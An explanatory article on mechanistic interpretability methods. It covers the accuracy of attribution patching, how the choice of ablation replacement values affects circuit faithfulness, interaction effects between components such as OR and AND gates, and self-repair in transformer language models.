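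Correcting the estimate for a single component takes one forward and two backward passes, about as much compute as five forward passes, while real patching takes only one forward pass. Zhang and Wang say their method is fast at scale because it handles all components in one calculation, in which δ contains every component's change, and then reads off each component's part of Hδ. But each part then includes interactions with all the other changes. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, both equal to 1, and the replacement for each is 0. Removing either one alone lowers the metric by 1, and the gradient estimates this correctly. The combined calculation adds 0.5 to each estimate for an interaction that occurs only when both are removed, so it wrongly gives −0.5.

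The correction can therefore take little compute for a whole network or be accurate to second order for each component, but not both. Zhang and Wang report between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters, in the same range as the roughly 20 hours needed to patch every head of Llama-3.1-8B. In a later paper, Zhang and colleagues give the changes random signs so that the interactions cancel on average, but this makes the individual estimates noisy.

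### Predicting which estimates are wrong

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

|½δᵀHδ| / |∇F·δ|

A score near zero suggests that the gradient is accurate, and a score near 1 or above means that curvature could change the estimate completely. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, the badly underestimated head from the previous section, has a score of 1.32. The one-step correction raises its estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the real effect, and moves it from 27th place to 12th.

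Zhang and Wang tested how well the score detects estimates with errors above 50%, using 3,600 components of Pythia-410M. At the recommended threshold of 0.3, it detected 89% of these estimates, but only 36% of the components it flagged had such large errors. Per 100 components, it flagged 40, of which about 26 were false alarms, and missed about 2 with large errors. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects, for which a ratio of two small numbers is unstable.

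The score can also be zero when the error is large. When a sigmoid's input moves from 0 to −12, the estimated change in output is six times the real one, but the score is zero because the curvature at the starting point is zero.

Zhang and Wang propose calculating the score for every component and correcting only those above the threshold. On the two-names task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 captured 97% of the benefit, and they estimate that this takes 28% of the compute of a full correction. But the score contains the same Hessian product as the one-step correction, so calculating it for every component also provides every correction, and skipping some of them saves no compute. The score is more useful for deciding which components to actually patch.

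### Changing the backward pass

Other methods keep the low cost of attribution patching and change the rules by which the backward pass calculates slopes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Their main changes for transformers are:

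- LayerNorm's scaling factor stays fixed at its value on the clean prompt.
- An activation function such as GELU contributes its output divided by its input, instead of its slope.
- Attention weights stay fixed, so the backward pass ignores effects on where a head attends.
- Where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, each receives half the credit.

Holding the scaling factor constant corrects the prediction in the previous section's LayerNorm example from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The rule for activation functions is exact when the patch sets a neuron's input to zero, and approximate for other replacement values. For example, at an input of 1, GELU has an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.84, as the rule predicts, whereas the gradient predicts a drop of 1.08.

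Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of two-names prompts in eight models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Attribution patching can therefore fail almost completely even on the field's most familiar task. RelP improved the correlation most for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and less for attention outputs.

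The main weakness of RelP is its treatment of attention. It gives a component no credit for changing which positions a later head attends to. Edin and colleagues object that this may discard crucial information. Like RelP, their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), holds the LayerNorm scale constant and divides credit between multiplied quantities, but it keeps the gradient through the softmax and recalculates it as if the attention were more evenly spread.

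In the previous section's example, a head divides its attention equally between two positions with the same content, and the gradient for each score is zero. Suppose a third position has different content and receives no attention, and GIM spreads the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If raising either of the first two weights increases the output at a rate of 1 and raising the third has no effect, the slope for each of the first two scores becomes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. This correctly indicates that the pair matters. But removing only one of the two scores has no effect, so the gradient of zero is a better estimate of that removal than 0.08.

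This difference in aims helps explain why Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than the uncorrected gradient on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the two-names task in GPT-2, its top-5 error was 55%, compared with 18% for the gradient. In a separate comparison in the same study, on heads in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. The result depends on whether the error is measured mainly on the most important components, so neither figure describes GIM's accuracy in general.

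### Measuring a few effects exactly

Guided-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, patches a limited number of components and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest. It relies on the observation that many components' estimation errors have the same sign on the same prompt. The method divides the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates and patches a small random sample from each group. It then adds the median error in the sample to the estimate of every unpatched component. It uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

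The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20. Adding 0.20 to every estimate would make most of them worse.

Across three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP with 256 real patches per layer had an average error 17% to 26% lower than a baseline that used the same running time only to patch the components with the largest estimates. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the error was 11% to 24% lower. Guided-AP needs a random sample to calculate the shift. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated it from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings, because those components were not typical of the rest.

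A researcher who needs only the ten components with the largest effects gains little from the correction, because both Guided-AP and the baseline found nearly all of them. Which method reached an average error of 1% sooner depended on the task. On the two-names task in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP took about 2 seconds per layer and the baseline took 16. On subject–verb agreement, the baseline needed only 32 patches and was faster. On facts, Guided-AP did not reach the target.

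The second version of the method learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts, then corrects the component's average effect on new prompts without further patching. On facts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues project that the computation saved will make up for the initial measurements after 500 to 2,700 prompts. On the two-names task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction raised the error by 52%. The initial measurements favoured prompts on which a component's estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical of the rest.

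### Variation across prompts and settings

Even exact measurements of a component's effect vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so using the gradient adds more noise.

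This variation affects which connections end up in a circuit. Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to 100 random resamples of the same set of prompts, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 under resampling.

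Changing the method had larger effects. In instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Méloux and colleagues changed both the replacement value and how scores were combined across prompts. On the task about years, this produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so this test could not determine which was the better explanation.

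Some of the other comparisons are less informative about the model. On the two-names task, two circuits had an index of 0.071, but they contained only nine and six connections, and each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. A low index for two circuits that do not work is weak evidence that working circuits are unstable. The index also counts every connection equally, so it can fall when a few unimportant connections enter or leave the selection.

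Some of the variation probably comes from real differences in how the model handles different prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that sentences built on different templates activate different circuits, even within one task. It also introduced another scoring method, CEAP, which produced circuits at least as stable under resampling as those of EAP-IG and about equally faithful. A better estimator can therefore remove some of the instability, but mixing templates can still average several mechanisms into one circuit.

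### What a researcher can trust

Gradients are safest when used to choose a generous shortlist of components to patch. On the two-names task in GPT-2, the top 26 heads by estimate included 25 of the real top 26. A list of 30 would have included the missing head and required only four more patches per prompt. In π0.5, however, a long list would not have been enough, because estimated and real effects were almost unrelated. Before relying on a shortlist in a new model, researchers can patch a random sample of components from the whole range of estimates, as Guided-AP does. The shortlist is unsafe if components with low estimates have large effects.

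Rankings are less dependable, especially on single prompts. Zhang and Wang averaged each head's absolute effect over many prompts and compared the estimated and real rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the gradient estimates put 68% to 86% of all pairs of heads in the right order. Even in the test with the highest value, on facts in Gemma-2-2B, the estimated top five heads on individual prompts included fewer than half of the real top five. A ranking by average effect can support the claim that one group of heads matters more than another, but not that the fourth head matters more than the sixth.

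The sign of an estimate indicates whether deleting a component should weaken or strengthen the behaviour. The sign is informative when the estimate is much larger than the curvature correction, but a modest error can reverse it when the estimate is close to zero, as happened in π0.5.

A gradient approximation can be accurate enough to select the right heads and still misestimate the effect of one of them by a factor of four. A claim that a head accounts for a given share of a behaviour should therefore rest on a real patch rather than on the head's gradient.

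## Does it matter what replaces the removed part?

A real patch is a better standard than a gradient, but its result depends partly on the value that replaces the removed output. Every removal has to supply such a value because the network cannot run without one, and later layers respond to it as well as to the loss of the original.

### What each replacement deletes

A component's output on a prompt is the sum of its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average. Zero replacement deletes both, while mean replacement deletes only the deviation and keeps whatever the component contributes on every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, apply this distinction to the two-names task. Zeroing tests for the whole mechanism, including the part that predicts that a name should come next. Replacing with the mean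 over similar sentences leaves that part intact and tests only the choice between the names.

Zeroing can therefore damage a model in ways that have little to do with the task. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Removing heads they had linked to reasoning lowered the score on a mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6. Removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered that score and the scores on three other benchmarks to zero. The trivia heads are unlikely to do the mathematics, but later layers may depend on some steady output from them. Zeroing a head removes both this steady output and any work the head does on the task, so a lower score does not show which one the model needed.

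When the replacement value comes from another prompt, researchers either pick that prompt at random (resampling) or choose a contrasting one (counterfactual replacement), as in activation patching.

| Replacement | What it deletes | What it puts in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the constant part | A value that may be far from normal |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the reference set | A blend that may match no real prompt |
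| Resampled | Whatever is specific to this prompt | Details of an unrelated prompt |
| Counterfactual | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Evidence for the contrasting answer |

Each of these replacements can put later layers into states that never occurred in training. Suppose a head outputs 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, equally often. Its mean output is 0, a value it never produces. A resampled value is always 1 or −1, but it may signal a plural subject while every other head signals a singular one.

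Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that almost any internal replacement creates an unfamiliar combination of neuron values, because a neuron's value is usually almost fully determined by the other neurons in its layer. An unfamiliar combination is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions produce unnatural internal states, and that some of these states activate "hidden pathways" that can mislead a researcher. It offers no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard partly because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

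Counterfactual values stay closest to normal, but they supply evidence for a different answer. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) cut every connection in eight lightly retrained models by replacing its value with the one from the contrasting prompt. On a two-choice test of subject–verb agreement, a network with no relevant information should score about 50%. All eight scored below 38%, and GPT-2 scored 17%, because the models tended to give the contrasting prompt's answer.

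### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into deletion, which is the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, which is the insertion of misleading information. For example, a classifier with two equally likely inputs might rely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, the best possible output gives each label a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the classifier loses the same information but gives the wrong label a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite.

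Their method, optimal ablation, tries to measure deletion alone. It replaces component A with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a\* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here X is a prompt drawn from the task, M(X) is the full model's output, and M_A(X, a) is the output when the component has the value a on every prompt. L is the KL divergence between the two outputs, and E is the average over prompts. The component's importance is the loss at a\*.

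No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. The expected loss from a randomly drawn value is a weighted average of the losses from different constants, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. This result covers zero, mean and resampled values, but not counterfactual ones, because the contrasting prompt shares most of its words with the original and can still carry information about it. If the rest of the network were linear and the loss were squared error, the best constant would be the mean. In real networks, Li and Janson search for the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

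They compared the replacements on every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using the two-names task.

| Replacement | Average loss caused | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
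| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the inserted value caused about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing and two-thirds of the damage from mean replacement. The median component's optimal and counterfactual losses were similar, but the average counterfactual loss was about eight times the average optimal loss, so the two methods must disagree strongly about a few components.

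The choice of replacement also affects how good a whole circuit looks. Li and Janson used their search method, uniform gradient sampling, to look for better circuits than the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With mean, resampled or counterfactual values outside the circuit, they found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, so the hand-made circuit looks close to the best available only when optimal constants are used.

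A third experiment examined where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Researchers had corrupted the words naming a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with random noise, then restored parts of the network to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring five consecutive MLP layers at the subject's last token recovered 19.3% of the lost probability, and Li and Janson recovered 33.8% by restoring the same layers at all of the subject's tokens. When they corrupted the subject with an optimal constant instead of noise, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%. The last token's share of the effect fell from 57% to 32%, which weakens the claim that the last token has a special role in recall.

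### Can the constant help too much?

An optimised constant might activate a mechanism that the network does not normally use on the task. Suppose a backup route switches on only when a certain head outputs 5, which it never does on the task's prompts. The optimisation could choose 5 as the replacement value, and removing the head would then look harmless even though the network normally depends on it. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant routes. Evidence of self-repair, discussed in the next section, weakens that argument.

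They also tested whether constants could make arbitrary parts of the network perform the task. Random circuits of 400 to 500 connections had an average loss of 2.72 on the two-names task even with optimised constants, while a circuit found by search had a loss of 0.18. Constants alone evidently cannot create the behaviour. The more worrying possibility is that a search that adjusts the circuit and the constants together might find a route the network does not use. The test does not rule this out, because random circuits are not selected for such a route.

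The best constant also depends on which other components are removed. A value that does the least harm when one head is removed may not do so when a hundred are. Li and Janson optimise the constants again for each circuit they evaluate. For their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues instead calculate one vector per component in advance and reuse it throughout circuit discovery.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

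Miller and colleagues examined how such choices affect the faithfulness of published circuits. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, whether they removed components or connections, and whether they did so at every token position.

Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit using mean replacement on whole heads at specified positions. Scores were lower with resampled values instead of means or with removal at every position, and higher when connections were cut instead of heads. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other versions scored below 0%.

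How faithfulness was averaged across prompts also mattered. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives a faithfulness of 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt instead gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent.

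A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why no single procedure is correct. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so the connection is left out of the circuit, but zeroing destroys it, so the connection is included. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." The replacement determines whether working out positions is part of the task, so each circuit is right for a different task.

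*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports a compatible result. Activation patching, which replaces removed activations with those from a contrasting prompt, made it easier for circuits to score well, but replacing them with their mean produced much more complete circuits. The contrasting prompt supplies whatever information the two prompts share, so a circuit can score well without computing that information itself.

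The choice between zero and mean replacement matters little when units' average activations are very close to zero, because the two replacements are then almost the same intervention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most associated with various grammatical rules. The effects of zero and mean replacement had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations are very close to zero in those five models but often far from zero in GPT-2. Li and Janson measured their large gap between zero and mean replacement in GPT-2, so newer models may well have a smaller one.

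Other results fit this explanation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 when their activations were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of problems. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights instead of activations. Using zero or the matrix's overall mean gave nearly identical results, because the mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

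Counterfactual values can give different results from zeros and means, even when those two agree. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed neurons it had linked to language from Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on language tasks fell by 19.6 with counterfactual values, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means, while accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than 1 each time. All three replacements support the claim that these neurons specialise in language, but the ratio of the effect on language tasks to the effect on other tasks ranges from 10 to 49, so the measured degree of specialisation depends heavily on the replacement.

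Some qualitative conclusions are less robust. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared its circuits with a control group of heads that it calls "near-zero". A 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained 69.9% of its accuracy with only the control heads kept and the others zeroed, yet zeroing the control heads reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. This may be because zeroing the other heads also removes some that interfere with the task, so a high score need not mean that the model normally relies on the heads that remain. To address this sensitivity, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit should pass every test.

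### When every patch works and no removal does

Different replacement values can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a component matters. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that patching any one of several components can flip a decision that no single removal would flip.

In the theory, the network adds up contributions from several carriers, such as heads or MLP blocks, and the sign of the total score determines its decision. Take an input B with a negative score of −m, and a contrasting input A with a positive score. Suppose a carrier contributes p to the score on A and q on B. Patching it from A into B changes B's score by p − q. Deleting it through its weights sets its contribution to zero, which changes the score by −q. The decision flips when the change exceeds m. Every single patch therefore flips the decision,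 and no single removal does, if every carrier satisfies

p − q > m > −q

For example, suppose there are three carriers, each contributing 1 on A and −0.5 on B, and the score includes a constant of 0.5. The score is then 3.5 on A and −1 on B. The condition holds because 1.5 > 1 > 0.5.

| Intervention on input B | Score | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| Patch one carrier from A | 0.5 | Yes |
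| Replace one carrier with its mean over A and B | −0.25 | No |
| Remove one carrier | −0.5 | No |
| Remove all three carriers | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching and deletion differ in the replacement value they use, although Khemais presents the difference as one between changing activations and changing weights. A replacement value r changes the score by r − q, where r = p for patching and r = 0 for deletion. Khemais also proves that deleting a direction from one component's output weights has the same effect as deleting it from that component's activation. In trained networks, the two procedures differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

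The theory assumes that contributions add up, that the readout is a linear function of their sum, and that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged. Real transformers violate the last assumption, since removing a head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer.

For a synthetic validation, Khemais trained small transformers to look up a value by its key, with a marker indicating whether the displayed token was the key or a scrambled version of it. In one network, patching the first MLP block changed the answer in 85% of cases, and the typical patch moved the output slightly further than the full difference between the two inputs. After Khemais removed the corresponding directions from the weights, the network still answered correctly on 57% of inputs, though the 43% error rate means that those directions mattered. Patching and removal clearly disagreed, but this network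 had only one component that could flip the answer, so it did not reproduce the case of several carriers.

### Which removal does an estimate approximate?

A gradient estimate also depends on a replacement value, because it multiplies the slope by r − a, so it approximates one particular removal. In the earlier example, the neuron has an activation of 2, a slope of 0.4 and a value of −1 on the contrasting prompt. If the network is exactly linear, attribution patching and the real patch both give −1.2, while zeroing the neuron changes the metric by −0.8. Someone who compared the estimate with zeroing would report a 50% overestimate, but the difference would come entirely from the replacement values.

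In general, write Eᵣ for the estimate with replacement r, and Rᵣ and Rₛ for the real effects with replacements r and s. Then

Eᵣ − Rₛ = (Eᵣ − Rᵣ) + (Rᵣ − Rₛ)

Only the first bracket measures the error of the relaxation. The second is the difference between two real interventions, so improving the gradient cannot reduce it.

Earlier tests of automated circuit discovery mixed zeroing with resampling. They ran three methods, including a gradient score, on the letter-counting transformer. All three used or approximated resampling, but their results were compared with the circuit that zeroing requires, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to cut connections and compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly.

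Matching the estimate to the removal is easy for most replacements. The slope is the same for all of them, so one backward pass is enough to estimate the effects of zero, mean and counterfactual values separately. Optimal constants are harder to match because a researcher has to find them first, and the constants depend on which components are removed.

The choice of replacement should depend on the claim being tested. To test whether a head helps the model choose Mary over John, it is suitable to replace the head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt. Zeroing a head is too weak a test of developers' claim that deleting it eliminated a capability, because the inserted zero may itself disrupt the behaviour. If replacing the head's output with a different constant restores the capability, the rest of the network could still perform it.

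## Why do single removals fail to predict joint ones?

Even when a researcher measures the exact effect of removing each component, with a suitable replacement value and no gradient estimates, each result describes a network with only one component missing. Most capabilities involve many components, and deleting a capability means removing them together. Adding up the single effects predicts the joint effect only if the components do not interact.

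### Three two-part examples

The multipliers a and b scale two components, where 1 leaves a component intact and 0 removes it. In an OR combination, either component is enough to produce the behaviour, while an AND combination requires both. In a plain sum, each component adds its own contribution. The table starts with both components intact.

| Combination | Metric | Gradient for each part | Loss from removing one part | Sum of the single losses | Real loss from removing both |
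|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | a + b − ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | ab | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For OR, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 while b is on. This is correct, because removing a alone does nothing. But it also suggests that removing both components is harmless, when doing so destroys the behaviour. For AND, removing either component destroys the behaviour, so adding the effects of the two single removals counts the same loss twice.

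The gradient matches every single removal in the table, so the wrong predictions come entirely from adding. Other functions produce both kinds of error. If the metric is (a + b)²/4, each gradient predicts a loss of 1, removing one component really costs 0.75, and removing both costs 1. The gradients add up to 2, which is too high by 1. Half of that error comes from misjudging the single removals and half from adding them up. In general, if Gᵢ is the estimated loss from removing component i, Rᵢ the real one and R₁₂ the real loss from removing both, then

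G₁ + G₂ − R₁₂ = (G₁ − R₁) + (G₂ − R₂) + (R₁ + R₂ − R₁₂)

Better gradients or exact patching can eliminate the first two brackets but not the third, which is the interaction between the components. This interaction appears in pruning theory as a cross term. It is −1 for OR, 1 for AND and 0 for the plain sum.

Testing pairs is not always enough either. If three routes can each produce the behaviour, removing any two of them has no effect.

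### Logic gates in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for these three patterns in GPT-2 small, among groups of connections that lead into the same component (the receiver). They called the additive pattern an ADDER gate.

Chen and colleagues identified the gates by searching for circuits with both directions of activation patching. Noising puts contrasting values into the clean run, and denoising puts clean values into the contrasting run. In the two-part examples, noising starts with both parts on and denoising with both off. Noising cannot detect an OR connection, because when one part is switched off the other still produces the behaviour. Denoising can, because switching on either part raises the metric from 0 to 1. Noising detects AND connections but denoising does not, and both detect ADDER connections. They therefore labelled each connection according to which directions found it.

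They then removed either one or two connections to the same receiver on the two-names task, repeating the test 30 times for each receiver. The table shows how much effect the receiver still had on the output, measured as a KL divergence.

| Gate | Both connections kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

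For OR gates, the losses from the two single removals add up to 0.02, while the joint loss is 0.28. For AND gates, they add up to 0.94, while the joint loss is 0.50. The sum is close to the joint loss only for ADDER gates, where the sum is 0.62 and the joint loss is 0.65.

The labels partly guarantee this pattern, since a connection counts as OR only if noising missed it. The joint losses are better evidence, because neither search removes just two connections from an otherwise intact network. The gates also fit what researchers already knew about the circuit. Connections in an OR gate almost always come from heads with the same role, as backups would, while those in an AND gate usually come from heads with different roles.

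### Which searches find OR connections?

Most circuit searches use noising, and they differ in how much of an OR gate they find:

- Gradient ranking scores each connection while the other is still on. Both scores are close to zero, so it finds neither.
- Greedy search, such as ACDC, permanently deletes any connection whose removal has little effect. It deletes the first connection, after which the second becomes essential and stays in the circuit. The order of testing determines which one survives.
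- A learned mask has to keep one connection to reproduce the output, but the penalty on circuit size discourages it from keeping both. The starting values of the mask determine which one survives.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer built to contain a known OR gate. Greedy search and the learned mask each found one of its two connections, and gradient ranking found neither.

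Their remedy is to score every connection in both directions and add the scores, which at most doubles the computation. In the OR example, the gradient for each part is 0 with both parts on and 1 with both off, so each part scores 1. Each part of an AND gate also scores 1, and each part of a plain sum scores 2. For gradients, the remedy amounts to averaging the gradients on the clean and contrasting prompts, which Hanna and colleagues tested as a simpler alternative to EAP-IG.

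To test completeness, Chen and colleagues deleted whole circuits of 2,000 connections and measured how often GPT-2 still gave the right name. With circuits chosen by gradient ranking, accuracy was 35% when the ranking used noising alone, 18% with denoising alone, and 14% with both. Denoising therefore accounts for most of the improvement in completeness, but circuits found by denoising alone reproduce the model's behaviour less well. Combining the two helped less with greedy search, where accuracy fell from 34% to 24%, and with learned masks, where it fell from 24% to 16%, as expected if those methods already find part of each OR gate.

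In a small unlearning test, researchers deleted circuits for giving harmful answers. Accuracy at reproducing those answers fell from 93% to 29% with gradient ranking, 31% with a learned mask and 13% with the combined method. Deleting even the most complete circuit left some of the harmful behaviour in place. The test did not measure how much the deletion damaged the model's other abilities.

The combined method also fails on some gates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify an XOR gate, which is active when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Changing either input has a large effect whether both start on or both start off, so the method would label the connections ADDER, but removing both inputs leaves the output at 0. Testing inputs one at a time also misses the inputs to a gate that needs any two of three, because removing one when all three are on changes nothing, and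 neither does adding one when all three are off.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues limit this problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the OR example, the second component's output is the same whether or not the first is present. In real networks, removing one component can also change the outputs of later components, because their inputs change. When this change partly compensates for the removal, researchers call it self-repair.

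Wang and colleagues' two-names circuit includes three heads, the name movers, that copy the right name to the output. While checking the circuit, the researchers found that removing all three at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to work with parts missing.

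*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. The study compared each layer's direct effect on the logit with its total effect, which includes the response of later layers, on 1,209 factual prompts. Later layers restored about 70% of the logit lost by removing an attention layer in the middle of the network.

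This compensation took two forms. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less. When the researchers removed the attention layer at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from these MLP blocks.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They found self-repair in many later layers, but its size varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the network compensated so much that its prediction improved after the removal.

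Part of the repair came from LayerNorm. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and removing the head makes the other contributions grow by 2%. The remaining 9.7 becomes 9.894, so the logit falls by 0.106 instead of 0.3, and LayerNorm has repaired about two-thirds of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm repairs roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they describe this figure as a rough guide. They advise against zeroing a head because that can shorten the stream by an especially large amount.

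Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons that normally counteract the head. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP block restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. However, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### When does self-repair break the sum?

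Self-repair makes direct effects unreliable, but single removals can still predict joint ones. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 times their total. Removing one head takes away 1, but the neuron then subtracts 0.7 less, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Removing both heads lowers the logit by 0.6, the sum of the single losses.

The sum of the single effects does not predict the joint effect when the compensation has a limit. If the neuron instead subtracts 0.7 only while both heads are active, the logit is 1.3 with both heads and 1 with either one. Removing either head alone lowers the logit by 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.3. The first removal stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, which offsets most of the loss, but the second removal lowers the logit by the full 1.

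It therefore matters whether self-repair in real networks is proportional or switches on at some point. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it is proportional within the normal range of activations. The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.

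Ahmad and colleagues changed the core's signal in steps and measured the contributions of later components. They express the strength of the signal as λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 when the core has the value for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

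Here ownᵣ is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γᵣ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γᵣ is a counterweight. It opposes the core in the intact model, and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 later components, including neurons and directions within heads, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths between them reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

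On this view, a removal relaxes an opposition that was already present rather than activating a dormant backup. This view also explains why zeroing can mislead. If a core neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it past the value for "false", to λ = −2. The measured repair is then partly a response to a strong signal for "false".

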